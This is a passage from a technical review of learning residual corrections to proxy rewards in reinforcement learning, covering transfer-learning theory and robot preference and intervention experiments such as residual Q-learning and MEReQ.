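where p is the number of input dimensions and α is roughly the number of derivatives the function has. Take a reward with four inputs. If α = 1, the error shrinks like n^(−1/3), and if α = 4, it shrinks like n^(−2/3). Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes a million labels for the rougher function and a thousand for the smoother one. A smooth correction to a rough proxy would get the second rate.

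This result belongs to the field of hypothesis transfer learning. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) defines the setting: the learner receives a function trained on a related task and a small sample from the new task, but none of the old data. A frozen proxy reward is one such function. The simplest method is the offset algorithm, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2014 and *Transfer learning for causal forest* (2026) restates. It works like fitting g to scores, with the old function in place of r0.

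The field also covers preferences. *Hypothesis Transfer Learning with Surrogate Classification Losses* (2023) analyses the sum of a given function and a learned one, trained by minimising a classification loss on the sum plus a squared penalty on the learned function. If the loss is logistic and the inputs are pairs of clips, this is the penalised preference fit for r0 + g.

*Smoothness Adaptive Hypothesis Transfer Learning* (2024) attributes the offset algorithm's benefit to the offset having a simpler structure than the target function, which it models as extra smoothness. *Transfer Learning for Functional Mean Estimation* (2024) describes a similar tradeoff, in which the learner can treat the target as if it were as smooth as the difference but must also estimate the source. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile changes abruptly at a threshold that depends on the smoothness of both functions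 and the amount of data. When the source is a hand-written proxy, it doesn't need to be estimated, so only the smoothness of the difference matters.

These guarantees can depend on details that practical systems change. *Theoretical Guarantees of Transfer Learning* (2018) gives a bound for a ridge correction whose output is cut off at −C and C. The bound requires C to be at least the largest possible label plus the largest value of the old function, so that the cut-off never excludes the right correction. Cao and colleagues set their limit of one point per step without such a requirement.

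### When the correction is harder to learn

Bastani warns that, in general, estimating a proxy's error can be harder than estimating the true model directly. One bad case is a proxy that is slightly wrong everywhere. Suppose each of the 30 weights is off by 0.18. The distance to the true weights is again 1, so a squared penalty still saves 29 labels. But an absolute-value penalty now saves almost none, because the labels must determine 30 separate corrections. In Bastani's simulation with random errors in every proxy weight, the corrected model was only slightly better than the weighted shortcut and much worse than the model given the errors.

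A correction also does badly when the true reward is simple and the proxy is complicated. For example, a robot may only have to reach a goal, while its proxy includes twelve shaping terms that an engineer added to make training easier, such as rewards for facing the goal, moving smoothly and keeping the arm low. If all 30 features are available, learning from scratch with an absolute-value penalty means finding one nonzero weight, with an error of about 6.8/n. The correction needs twelve nonzero weights to cancel the shaping terms. Its error would be 12/n even if the learner knew which twelve they were, and it is higher if the learner has to find them.

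These errors may damage the policy less than they suggest, because shaping terms of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) do not harm the policy if left in. But they still affect a clip's total reward, so the fit will use labels to remove them. The engineer may also want to keep the shaping because it helps the robot find the goal, which saves practice time but not labels.

How simple a correction is can also depend on how the learner represents it. In the tomato-watering environment, the proxy is wrong on the sprinkler square and right elsewhere. With a feature for "standing on the sprinkler", the correction has one nonzero weight. As a function of the agent's position, the correction is a sharp dip at a single point, and a learner biased toward smooth corrections will either miss the dip or spread it over neighbouring squares. With either representation, the learner needs labels that involve the sprinkler.

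### Adapting a proxy from the inside

Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, ask when cheap preferences can reduce the number of expert preferences that a language model needs. They do not assume that the difference between the two is small or sparse. Their example has many recommendations from student doctors and a few from an experienced one. The students' preferences define a proxy policy π̃, which assigns a probability distribution over answers to every prompt x. The expert's preferences define the true policy π†. Zhu and colleagues give four conditions:

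1. π†(·|x₁) = π†(·|x₂) if and only if π̃(·|x₁) = π̃(·|x₂). Students and expert sort patients into the same groups, although they may treat a group differently.
2. π†(X) ⊆ π̃(X), where X is the set of all prompts. Whatever advice the expert gives to some patient, the students also give to some patient, perhaps the wrong one.
3. π̃(X) ⊆ φ(V), where V is a bounded region with only D dimensions and φ is a one-to-one map that, like its inverse, stretches distances by at most a constant factor. A few numbers are then enough to specify any advice that the students or the expert would give.
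4. d(π†(·|x₁), π†(·|x₂)) ≤ L · d(π̃(·|x₁), π̃(·|x₂)), where d measures the distance between answer distributions and L is a constant. If the students give two patients nearly the same advice, the expert's advice to them can't be very different.

Under these conditions, one can turn the proxy policy into the true one by inserting a single function u:

π̃ = φ ∘ Θ ∘ τ and π† = φ ∘ Θ ∘ u ∘ τ.

The encoder τ turns the prompt into D + 1 proportions that sum to 1. The matrix Θ maps these to a point in V, and the decoder φ turns the point into an answer distribution. Training first fits all three parts to the proxy preferences. It then freezes them and fits only the adapter u to the expert's preferences. The adapter maps proportions to proportions.

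With the proxy, the bound on the number of expert labels depends on D instead of the much larger dimension of a general-purpose representation of prompts. The bound still grows very fast with D. Its main factor has the form (c√D/ε)^D, where ε is the permitted error and c is a constant. With c = 1 and ε = 0.1, this factor is 200 for D = 2 and 10¹⁵ for D = 10. The bounds with and without the proxy both give numbers of labels that are sufficient but may not be necessary, so comparing them doesn't prove that learning from scratch needs more. The analysis also assumes that the first stage has found the shared parts exactly.

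Unlike an added correction, the adapter changes the policy rather than the reward, and it receives only the encoder's output. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a student blames a morning headache on stress, while the expert orders a blood test because headaches at that time of day can have a serious cause. If the student blames stress for *every* headache, condition 1 fails. The encoder may then give morning headaches the same code as other headaches, and no adapter can separate them. A correction g that takes the whole prompt as input can still distinguish them, but it has more to learn.

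In other cases the adapter is easier to learn than an additive correction. Zhu and colleagues' conference slides give a toy example in which the proxy's log-probabilities are the true ones divided by five, apart from normalisation. The proxy favours the right answers too weakly, and one simple adjustment fixes this everywhere. Similarly, if the true reward is five times the proxy, an additive correction has to be four times the proxy, which is as complicated as the reward itself. A fitted scale factor c would also solve this problem.

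### Can anyone check the conditions before buying labels?

Nobody can confirm these conditions without labels, because they all concern the difference between the proxy and the true reward, which nobody can observe directly. Bastani needed plentiful booking data to show that the Expedia difference was sparse, and with that much data there was no need for a proxy. The offset method in *Transfer learning for functional linear regression via control variates* (2026) requires the designer to supply a set of sources that are unlikely to cause negative transfer.

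But some proxies have flaws that are easy to see. An engineer can read the code of a hand-written reward and count the terms that have no counterpart in the task. Comparing the typical size of the proxy with that of the labels can reveal a mismatch of units. Bastani corrected such a mismatch by scaling down the click data, since clicks were about ten times as frequent as bookings. For Zhu and colleagues' first two conditions, one can check whether the proxy separates a few pairs of cases that obviously call for different answers, or look for a necessary answer that it never gives. If the proxy fails any of these checks, there is good reason to change it, although passing them proves little.

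Knowing where a proxy came from also helps in judging whether a correction will need fewer labels. Bastani argues that the correction is often sparse because the mechanism behind it, such as a difference in how doctors order tests, usually affects a limited set of features. Zhu and colleagues suggest using their conditions to choose who supplies the cheap preferences. Student doctors have learned which symptoms matter, whereas crowd workers without medical training probably sort patients differently from an expert.

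The sensible next step is to buy a small batch of labels, which are useful even if the proxy turns out to be poor. Bastani trained on 70% of the true labels and used the other 30% to choose the strength of the penalty. A very weak penalty gives the from-scratch model and a very strong one gives the proxy, so the chosen strength indicates how far to trust the proxy. Someone with several candidate proxies can use the data to weight them, as *On Hypothesis Transfer Learning of Functional Linear Models* (2022) does to limit negative transfer.

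A pilot of this kind measures average error on the situations it includes. In Bastani's simulation, 30% of the true labels came to 45. If a proxy has a loophole that shows up in 1% of runs, 45 randomly chosen runs will miss it 64% of the time, and the penalty with the lowest validation error will then be one that leaves the loophole in place.

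## What have robot experiments with preferences found?

Only experiments can show whether a correction is easier to learn than the full reward, and results on simulated robots favour the correction. Cao and colleagues, who ran most of these experiments, got good policies sooner with a rough reward plus a learned correction than with a reward learned entirely from preferences. But a scripted teacher supplied nearly all of their preferences, and some of the gain probably comes from better exploration rather than from the correction being easier to learn.

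### How the tests worked

Cao and colleagues started from PEBBLE, an established algorithm for preference-based RL. PEBBLE stores every step the robot takes in a simulator and uses these steps to improve the policy. At fixed intervals, the teacher compares pairs of 50-step clips from the stored steps, and a reward network trains on the comparisons. Cao and colleagues replaced that network with r0 + g, where g is the bounded correction described earlier, computed by an ensemble of three small neural networks.

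The experiments used eight tasks. In four, a robot arm presses a button, sweeps a puck into a hole, opens a door or unlocks one. Two more repeat the button and puck tasks from camera images, and the last two are Walker-walk and a four-legged version, Quadruped-walk. The number of preferences ranged from 500 for Walker-walk to 10,000 for the puck. Each task was run ten times with different random seeds, and the reported figure averages the middle half of the results, so a few lucky or failed runs can't dominate it.

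The experiments used three kinds of proxy reward. The first was written by hand. For the arm, it was minus the sum of the distances from hand to object and from object to goal. GPT-5 wrote the second kind, producing five candidates per task. Cao and colleagues kept the one that executed best and never revised it. The third kind was a network trained on 50 demonstrations to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's.

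This imitation proxy required a lot of training. The demonstrations came from a policy that had already learned the task from the true reward, and fitting the network took another million simulated steps, twice as many as a full run on the button task. Outside a simulator, people would have to supply the demonstrations.

### Faster learning with fewer preferences

All three kinds of proxy beat PEBBLE on the arm tasks. GPT-5's did best, the hand-written one was also strong, and the imitation proxy came last. On Quadruped-walk, however, the imitation proxy reached a higher return, though it varied more between runs, and with camera images it came first. Part of that lead came from its image encoder, the part of the network that turns pictures into features, which the policy reused. When Cao and colleagues gave every method the same encoder, the other two proxies improved and overtook the imitation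 proxy, but PEBBLE still did poorly, especially on the puck.

The summary of the arm tasks compares methods at the first step where one of them has eight of its ten runs at 100% success. This shows how far behind the other methods are at that point, but they might have caught up soon afterwards, so the comparison is better evidence for faster learning than for a better final policy.

Preferences arrive on a fixed schedule, so a method that learns sooner has also used fewer of them. A more direct test was to collect fewer preferences. Collecting five per session instead of the usual 50 cut the total on the arm tasks from 5,000 to 500, and collecting 50 every 20,000 steps cut it to 1,250. PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% under both schedules, while the corrected reward's stayed at 85% or more with the hand-written proxy or GPT-5's. The imitation proxy performed poorly when sessions were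 small. Cao and colleagues think this is because demonstrations cover only some of the situations the robot gets into, which leaves more to correct.

Adding a proxy and a correction also sped up learning with two methods besides PEBBLE. These were SURF, which generates extra labels automatically, and MRN, which also uses the policy's value estimates to train the reward. The MRN test on the button task used only 100 preferences.

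### What the proxy contributes

A proxy could help in two ways. It could leave a simpler function to learn, as in the theory of the last section. It could also lead the robot to the object early, so that the clips the teacher compares differ in meaningful ways and the labels are more informative. This could help even if the correction is no simpler than the full reward.

Several ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of the method, suggest that the proxy helps the robot explore. One proxy measured only the distance from the hand to the object and gave no reward for pressing the button or turning the lock. The correction had to supply that part of the task, but the policy still reached 100% success. With a proxy of zero everywhere, learning at first lagged behind PEBBLE. This is because PEBBLE starts with a period of practice without reward, in which the robot tries to reach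 varied states, and Cao and colleagues had removed this period from their method. A useful proxy apparently replaces it. Their main comparison therefore changes both the form of the reward and the way training begins.

One could separate the two explanations by fitting rewards with and without the proxy to the same fixed set of clips, then counting how many preferences each needs to predict new preferences. In the experiments, the reward also determines which clips the robot produces.

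A fourth proxy gave 1 point when the task was complete and 0 otherwise, and it also led to 100% success. But this proxy is part of the true reward, and a real robot would need a sensor or a person to detect that the door is unlocked.

The method also worked with a proxy that returned random numbers. This test is weaker than it looks, because if the numbers are drawn afresh at each step, every policy gets the same expected reward from them. They make the comparisons noisier but don't favour bad behaviour. The other proxies are mostly incomplete rather than exploitable, and the same method fails on reward-hacking benchmarks, where the proxy strongly rewards the wrong behaviour.

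### The negated proxy

One ablation reversed the sign of the hand-written proxy, so that it rewarded the robot for keeping its hand away from the object and the object away from the goal. A policy trained on this reward alone learned nothing useful, but one trained with a learned correction added reached 100% success on the button task. Cao and colleagues explain that the correction learns to associate low proxy values with preferred behaviour, which compensates for the reversed sign.

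This works only if the proxy is small enough, because g is a tanh output and stays between −1 and 1. Suppose the distances add up to R at the far end of the workspace and to 0 at the goal. The negated proxy is then R points higher at the far end. To cancel that difference, g must be R points lower at the far end than at the goal, and to restore the original proxy it must be 2R points lower. Only the difference matters, because every run has the same length, and g can differ by at most just under 2. So the correction can fully restore the original proxy if R is below 1, and it can make the goal the better place if R is below 2. If R is 2 or more, the far end keeps a higher corrected reward than the goal, whatever the correction learns.

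The answer therefore depends on the scaling, which the paper describes in two contradictory ways. By the formula in the main text, the proxy has a standard deviation of 1, so a range of 4 would be unremarkable and the correction could not reverse the proxy. According to the appendix, the distances range from about 0.01 to 1 and the normalisation left them unchanged. The explanation is possible on that scale, and the 100% success rate is a reason to believe the appendix.

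It is less certain that the correction inverted the proxy. Within 50,000 steps, or 500 preferences, the corrected reward agreed with the teacher on nearly every pair. The correction network receives r0 as an input, so it could have reached this agreement by learning one decreasing function of r0. It could also have learned the task from the state, as PEBBLE does, and cancelled the proxy. Repeating the test without r0 as an input would distinguish the two explanations, but the published ablations all keep it.

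A negated proxy can still do harm, as on the door-unlocking task, where the policy learned more slowly with it than with PEBBLE. An earlier version of *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Nabail and Rhinehart, 2025) listed the negated proxy among those that improve performance, but the door result doesn't support that as a general claim.

The bound also keeps the corrected reward below 1, because the hand-written proxy never exceeds 0. The benchmark's reward for pressing the button goes up to 10 points per step, so the corrected reward can't be a close estimate of it. The policy still learns, because a scripted teacher that always picks the higher total provides only rankings, and a reward on a different scale can reproduce them.

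### When some preferences are wrong

Cao and colleagues also tested two unreliable teachers. One chose its answers at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and the other reversed 10% or 15% of its answers, however obvious the right answer was. The table gives the success rates on the button task.

| Teacher | Preferences only | Hand-written proxy | GPT-5's proxy | Imitation proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
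| Bradley-Terry choices | 71.8% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 86.6% |
| 10% reversed | 16.0% | 98.8% | 91.3% | 46.5% |
| 15% reversed | 2.3% | 46.0% | 48.7% | 28.8% |

Comparisons within a row are fair, but the first row comes from PEBBLE after 300,000 steps and the other two from MRN after 500,000. The fall in the first column from 71.8% to 16.0% therefore does not measure how much worse reversed answers are than random ones.

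The Bradley-Terry teacher is also quite reliable. If one 50-step clip averages 0.1 points more per step than another, the total difference is 5 points, and the teacher picks the better clip 99.3% of the time. Since the reward goes up to 10 per step, errors are likely only when the clips are nearly equal.

Reversed answers are harder to deal with, and when the proxy is good they can make up most of its disagreements with the teacher. Suppose the proxy ranks 95% of pairs correctly and 10% of the teacher's answers are reversed at random. The teacher then contradicts a correct proxy in 9.5% of pairs and a wrong one in 4.5%, so about two thirds of the disagreements are the teacher's mistakes. With 15% reversed, the share is 77%. The fit reacts most to disagreements, so g at first learns largely from bad labels. It can recover because random reversals tend to average out, while the proxy's errors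 are systematic.

At that level, it's unclear whether the correction helped. Policies trained on the corrected rewards succeeded 29% to 49% of the time, while policies trained on uncorrected proxies succeeded up to 60% of the time in the earlier ablation. A correction fitted to bad labels may be worse than none, but the ablation used a different set-up, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

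### Five volunteers and a real arm

In one experiment, five volunteers replaced the scripted teacher and judged clips of the simulated arm opening a window. They gave 20 preferences every 10,000 steps for the first 200,000 steps, or 400 in all. The proxy was the distance from the robot's hand to the window's handle. Over five seeds, the corrected reward led to faster learning and higher success than PEBBLE, which made little progress with so few preferences.

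The screen showed volunteers each clip's total true reward above the animation, so their choices were not entirely independent of the benchmark. Cao and colleagues meant the number as a reference for close calls, and volunteers sometimes chose against it. But when two clips looked alike, volunteers could rely on the number, which nobody would have in a real application. The 400 preferences were therefore probably more consistent than ordinary human judgements.

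In the real-robot tests, a policy trained in simulation controlled a Franka Panda arm without further training. In Reach, the arm moves its hand to a cube. In Push, it pushes the cube to a goal, and in Pick-and-Reach, it lifts the cube to a goal. A trial succeeded if the hand in Reach, or the cube in the other two tasks, ended within 5 cm of its target. The proxy reward for Reach measured distance along only one axis, and the proxy reward for the other two tasks measured the distance from the hand to the cube.

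| Task | Simulated steps | PEBBLE | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 50,000 | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| | 100,000 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| | 150,000 | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Push | 400,000 | 40.0% | 41.6% |
| | 600,000 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| | 800,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Pick-and-Reach | 400,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | 600,000 | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| | 800,000 | 0.0% | 95.0% |

In Reach and Push, PEBBLE nearly catches up by the last checkpoint. Cao and colleagues describe each entry as an average over five seeds with 20 trials each, but a rate of 33.3% is impossible with 100 trials. All the rates fit 60 trials, the number left if only the middle three seeds are averaged. The final differences in Reach and Push would then be three trials each, which could easily be chance.

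Pick-and-Reach is different because PEBBLE never succeeded, while the corrected reward worked in most trials. The proxy doesn't account for the goal or for lifting the cube, but it does bring the hand to the cube, and no clip can show the cube moving until the hand is there. This result is the best evidence that the proxy helps with exploration.

A program generated the preferences by applying the true reward in simulation, so the real arm wasn't used to learn the reward. The schedule implies 6,000 preferences by step 600,000. The experiment shows that the resulting policies transfer to a physical robot, but it doesn't test learning from human preferences on one.

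### Is fine-tuning really worse?

Fine-tuning the imitation proxy on preferences got stuck at 20% success on the button task because the gradient almost vanished when the training objective changed. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the change itself, but saturation could have the same effect. The imitation network's output is bounded, so it responds very little to changes in the weights when it is close to its limit. With a tanh, for instance, the gradient at an output of 0.99 is 2% of its value at zero. Clips of 50 steps make this worse, since small differences per step add up to confident predictions, for which the preference loss also has almost no gradient. If saturation was the cause, rescaling the output before fine-tuning might fix it.

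*FLoRA* (2025) takes a more cautious approach to fine-tuning. It adapts an existing reward network to a new style of behaviour with a low-rank update, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a layer's weights. A layer of 256 by 256 units has 65,536 weights, but a rank-4 update has only 2,048 adjustable numbers. Like a residual reward model, FLoRA keeps the original frozen and learns a correction, but it adds the correction to the weights instead of the reward.

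*FLoRA* compares SURF with and without this adaptation, using returns under the new style. On a button task with 200 preferences, the return was −7.9 with the adaptation and −21 without it. With 400 preferences, it was −5.2 and −13.4. When a wall was in the way, the adaptation had a small advantage with 200 preferences and none with the larger number. So low-rank updates to a reward network can work on the same kind of robot task where ordinary fine-tuning failed. A direct comparison between these updates and an added correction would be more useful than either result alone.

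### CoRe: rewritten code plus a learned reward

*CoRe*, which Ni and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces the human labeller with a vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which compares video clips. GPT-4.1 mini writes the proxy as code. On the Meta-World tasks, each clip lasts 20 steps, and Gemini receives three frames from it. Gemini first describes how far each frame is from a picture of the completed task, then names the better clip or gives no preference. The second reward learns from these preferences. Gemini provides 20 of them every 4,000 steps, up to 500 per task, so labelling ends after the first fifth of training.

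The code also changes, with four new versions in each round. Ni and colleagues use the preferences to choose between them, except before training starts, when they choose the first version by task completion. *CoRe* therefore needs some measure of success at the start, which the simulator provides.

In the published algorithm, *CoRe* fits its learned reward separately from the reward written in code, and combines the two only when it stores a step for the policy to learn from. The results are therefore evidence for adding a learned reward to one written in code, not for a jointly fitted correction.

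Over seven Meta-World tasks, the sum averaged 99.0% success, compared with 99.3% for the benchmark's own detailed reward. Eureka, an earlier method in which a language model rewrites reward code to raise task completion, averaged 75.5%. The code alone already reached 100% on two tasks, so only the other five show what each part contributes.

| Task | Code alone | Learned reward alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
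| Sweep Into | 93.3% | 94.0% | 97.3% |
| Button Press | 59.3% | 8.7% | 100.0% |
| Dial Turn | 89.0% | 36.0% | 98.0% |
| Hammer | 54.0% | 49.3% | 98.0% |
| Peg Insert | 88.0% | 36.0% | 100.0% |

Each figure averages only three runs, but the gains on Button Press and Hammer are too large to dismiss. On Button Press, adding the learned reward raises the code's success rate from 59% to 100%, even though the learned reward almost never works alone. Exploration is again a likely reason, because the code brings the arm to the button and the comparisons then cover the final movement.

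Better models for either part didn't produce the same gain. On Hammer, replacing GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5.4 raised the code's success rate from 54.0% to 54.7%, at nine times the cost. Using Gemini 3 Flash raised the learned reward's success rate from 49.3% to 62.6%. The vision-language model's estimates of each frame's importance mattered more. The fit uses them to assign credit among the frames of a preferred clip, and without them the learned reward's success rate was only 12.7% on Hammer and 0% on Peg Insert.

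The clipping of both rewards at −0.5 and 0.5 is hard to reconcile with the results. Ni and colleagues' example of generated code for Sweep Into adds one term for the hand's closeness to the cube and another for the cube's closeness to the hole, for a total of up to 1. With the hand at the cube, the total passes 0.5 once the cube is within 35 cm of the hole. Clipping would make the code's reward flat within that distance, so only the learned reward could guide the cube the rest of the way. But code alone reached 93.3% on this task, so probably either the final version used a different scale or the clipping was less strict than the text suggests.

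Judged by task completion, 51.5% of the vision-language model's labels were right, 15.0% were wrong, and 33.5% expressed no preference. When the model did choose, it was wrong 23% of the time. *CoRe* still succeeded, although a 15% error rate had severely impaired Cao and colleagues' method. The mistakes were probably of a different kind. A model that compares images should err mostly when two clips are similar, and it can give no preference, while Cao and colleagues' teacher reversed obvious answers as often as difficult ones. *CoRe* also uses the labels to choose between versions of the code, where a wrong label matters only if it changes which version is chosen.

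The policies also worked on physical UR5 arms, again without further training. In 20 trials per task, *CoRe* opened a drawer 90% of the time, turned a dial 70% and drove in a nail 80%. The best competing method for each task succeeded 80%, 45% and 35% of the time, respectively. *CoRe* also folded a cloth to within 3.2 cm, compared with 4.5 cm for the next best method.

### Trading off instead of correcting

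In *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023) also combine an existing reward with preferences, but they treat the existing reward as a goal in its own right. They first train a policy on this baseline and then ask people to compare pairs of its trajectories. They learn a second reward from the answers and look for Pareto-optimal policies, which can't do better on one reward without doing worse on the other.

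*Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024) tested a robot that follows a model of social forces to get past pedestrians to its goal. The robot's behaviour can shift smoothly between the baseline and what people prefer. Suppose the baseline rewards short routes and people like the robot to keep its distance. Both aims are reasonable, and a hospital might want shorter routes at night, when the corridors are empty. A set of Pareto-optimal policies allows that change without new labels, whereas a residual model produces one policy for one fixed compromise.

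The trade-off is the wrong tool if the baseline contains an error. In the tomato-watering example, the proxy rewards standing on the sprinkler. A weighted sum still rewards this, and a designer can only reduce that reward by lowering the weight on the whole baseline. A correction can remove the sprinkler reward and keep the rest.

Cao and colleagues criticise Marta and colleagues for needing hand-tuned weights. The criticism is fair, but their own method also requires the designer to choose a similar setting, the bound on g relative to the size of the proxy, which determines how far preferences can override the proxy.

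### How much rests on scripted teachers

Cao and colleagues computed preferences from the true reward for all eight main tasks, the ablations and the Franka arm's training. People supplied the labels only in the window experiment. Ni and colleagues replaced scripted preferences with a model's judgements, which they checked against task completion, not against what people would choose. Marta and colleagues collected people's preferences, but their method doesn't correct the baseline.

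A scripted teacher has two advantages over a person. It can detect differences of a hundredth of a point between two 50-step clips in which a person would see the arms moving in much the same way, and it compares clips by total reward, exactly as the fitting formula assumes. Both advantages should matter most early in training, when most clips show failures that look alike. They help PEBBLE and the corrected reward alike, so they needn't bias the comparison between the two. But they make the absolute numbers, such as 500 preferences for 85% success, optimistic for human teachers, who are sometimes unsure.

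If the proxy helps mainly by bringing the robot to the object, the advantage over PEBBLE might be larger when people give the preferences. People can judge an arm that touches the button more easily than one that waves about. The window experiment is consistent with this, but it covers one task and five seeds, and the true reward was shown on the screen.

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published an independent replication of Cao and colleagues' results. Neither they nor Ni and colleagues tested the other group's method, and the two button tasks differ in the direction of the press and the source of the labels, so the published success rates aren't enough to tell whether it works better to fit the correction jointly or separately.

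## Can a correction be learned from human interventions?

A correction can also come from a person who watches a policy and takes control when it misbehaves. This suits policies that already work fairly well, but often nobody knows the reward behind such a policy. For example, a driving policy that imitates recordings of human drivers comes without an r0 to which a designer could add g.

### Replacing the unknown reward

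*Residual Q-Learning* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2023) shows how to train on the reward r0 + g when the correction g is known but r0 is not, given a policy π0 that is optimal for r0. The method adds the correction to the reward, whereas residual policy learning adds one to the action.

The derivation assumes that π0 is a maximum-entropy policy. Such a policy maximises its total reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, and a number α, the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. Its action probabilities are

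π0(a|s) = exp(Q0(s, a)/α) / Z(s).

Q0(s, a) is the total, including later bonuses, that the policy can expect after taking action a in state s, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Better actions are more likely, so the probabilities contain information about their values. Taking logarithms and writing V0(s) for α log Z(s) gives

α log π0(a|s) = Q0(s, a) − V0(s).

Q0(s, a) is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′, r0(s, a) + γE[V0(s′)], where E is the average over possible next states. Substituting this gives

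α log π0(a|s) = r0(s, a) + γE[V0(s′)] − V0(s).

The last two terms are a shaping term with Φ = V0, which doesn't change the best policies. Training on α log π0 + g therefore leads to the same policy as training on r0 + g.

Li and colleagues get there by a longer route that also yields an algorithm. They define QR(s, a) as the amount by which the correction changes the value of an action, and show that it obeys

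QR(s, a) = g(s, a) + γE[α log Σ exp((QR(s′, a′) + α log π0(a′|s′))/α)].

The sum is over the next actions a′, and the expression in square brackets is a soft version of the maximum over them. Neither r0 nor Q0 appears in the equation. A learner can start with any estimate of QR, update it repeatedly using the right-hand side, and then choose actions with probabilities proportional to π0(a|s) · exp(QR(s, a)/α).

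Suppose α is 1 and the delivery robot's old policy was trained only to keep routes short. It takes the wet 10 m path 88% of the time and the dry 12 m path 12% of the time, so the log-odds of the wet path are 2. A correction of −5 for the wet floor lowers the log-odds to −3, so the robot now takes the wet path 5% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward would take it equally often, and the learner doesn't need to know the path lengths to get this result.

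The substitution also works for planning while the robot is running. *Residual-MPPI* (2024) fits a model of the environment to 2,000 steps of data and uses it to choose actions. On three simulated robots, this earned about as much reward as residual Q-learning did after 4 million steps of practice. It also beat planners that had access to the old policy's actual reward or value function. Besides replacing the missing reward, the old policy evidently helps because the planner samples actions from it and so starts with sensible candidates.

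### What if the old policy only imitates?

The assumption that π0 is optimal for some reward is a weak one. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) proves that any policy that gives every action some probability is the maximum-entropy optimum for the reward α log π0. The mathematics therefore also works for an imitation policy, which *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) describes as an advantage of the method. But that reward may have little to do with what the policy's demonstrators wanted.

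The first danger is that the network imitating the demonstrators is overconfident. If they almost always took the wet path, it may give that path a probability of 99.9%, which is a log-odds of 6.9. The same correction of −5 leaves 1.9, and the robot still crosses the wet floor 87% of the time. Li and colleagues multiply log π0 by a weight that the designer tunes, because α is usually unknown. A weight of 0.29 would fix this decision, but it would also scale down the old policy's preferences everywhere else, including where they were about right.

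Actions that no demonstrator tried are another problem. The imitation network has to give them some probability, but the data don't determine whether it is one in a thousand or one in a billion. When that probability is turned into a reward, the smaller number gives a far heavier penalty.

Performance collapsed when Pronovost and colleagues tried a correction of zero on a simulated running robot, although in theory this should leave the policy unchanged. Their policy network squashed its actions into the range from −1 to 1, which can make extreme actions more probable than the action the policy normally takes. They suspect that training moved the policy towards those extremes. Replacing π0 with a narrow bell curve around its usual action made training stable. However, log π0 then becomes a squared penalty for departing from that action, equally strong in every state, so it no longer shows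 where the old policy strongly favoured one action and where it gave many actions similar probabilities.

### Inferring the correction from takeovers

Residual Q-learning requires the correction g as an input. *MEREQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) infers g from interventions by a person, who takes over from the policy and hands control back when satisfied. It represents g as a weighted sum of features, such as whether a car is in the right-hand lane, and starts with all weights at zero.

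The method assumes that a stretch of the person's behaviour becomes exponentially more likely as its total reward rises. The direction in which to change a feature's weight is then given by the feature's total over the steps the person controlled, minus the total expected from the current policy over the same number of steps. If the person keeps right more than the policy does, the weight on the right-hand lane goes up. Residual Q-learning then updates the policy in a simulator, and the weight and policy updates alternate until the totals roughly agree. The person then supervises the new policy, and the process ends once takeovers fill less than a chosen share of the time, such as 5%.

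The person does not take over during most of a supervised run, and MEReQ uses those steps too. It treats the first part of each uninterrupted stretch as "good-enough" behaviour and adds it to the person's own, but leaves out the last part, which led to the takeover.

In the highway task, the old policy changes lanes freely on a three-lane road to go faster. The true reward adds 0.5 for driving in the right-hand lane and 0.25 for the middle one. In the other task, a robot arm pushes a wine bottle to a goal, and the old policy may push it near the top, which can tip it over. The true reward is higher for a low contact point. A scripted expert supervised both tasks in simulation. On the highway, the expert took over after the car twice in a row picked an action that the expert would choose less than 20% of the time. A person then supervised the highway task using a keyboard, and supervised a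 real robot arm using a 3D mouse.

The table gives the number of time steps under the expert's control before takeovers fell below 5%. The two baselines use the same model of the expert but infer the whole reward. One starts from the old policy and the other from a random one.

| Task and expert | Correction only | Whole reward, old policy | Whole reward, random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, scripted | 2,252 | 4,330 | 4,363 |
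| Bottle, scripted | 2,342 | 2,976 | 5,298 |
| Highway, person | 654 | 1,270 | 2,482 |
| Bottle, person | 423 | 564 | 879 |

Learning only the correction took the fewest steps in every row. In simulation it also did better, on average over eight runs, than two methods that imitate the expert's actions directly. The advantage on the bottle task is uncertain, though, because the confidence intervals of the first two columns overlap for both kinds of expert.

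The comparison probably favours the correction, because MEReQ is given a list of the features whose weights may be wrong. Only one weight was wrong in each task, so if the list contained just that feature, MEReQ had to learn one weight while the baselines had to learn three or four. Correcting a single known weight is the easiest kind of sparse correction, and a designer who doesn't know what is wrong with a policy can't supply such a short list.

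The trials with people are also small, with three runs per method. The experimenters told the person what to prefer, and the highway display showed the proxy reward and the correction for the current state. The results also depend on the person's tolerance, because takeovers are both the training data and the measure of performance. A supervisor who grows tired or trusting will intervene less, and the policy will reach the 5% threshold sooner without having improved.

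Using the uninterrupted stretches cut the number of steps on the simulated bottle task from 3,338 to 2,342 but made no clear difference on the highway. Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit to less sampling noise, since a good policy leaves few takeovers to learn from. Learning from takeovers alone may also bias the correction. Suppose the policy already keeps right most of the time, with an average lane feature of 0.9, and the expert takes over only when the car strays into the left-hand lane. A four-step takeover might then have feature values of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, an average of 0.63. MEReQ compares this with the policy's average over whole runs, so it would lower the weight on keeping right, even though the expert was moving right as fast as possible. The uninterrupted stretches, where the car is mostly in the right-hand lane, counteract this.

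### Emergency stops

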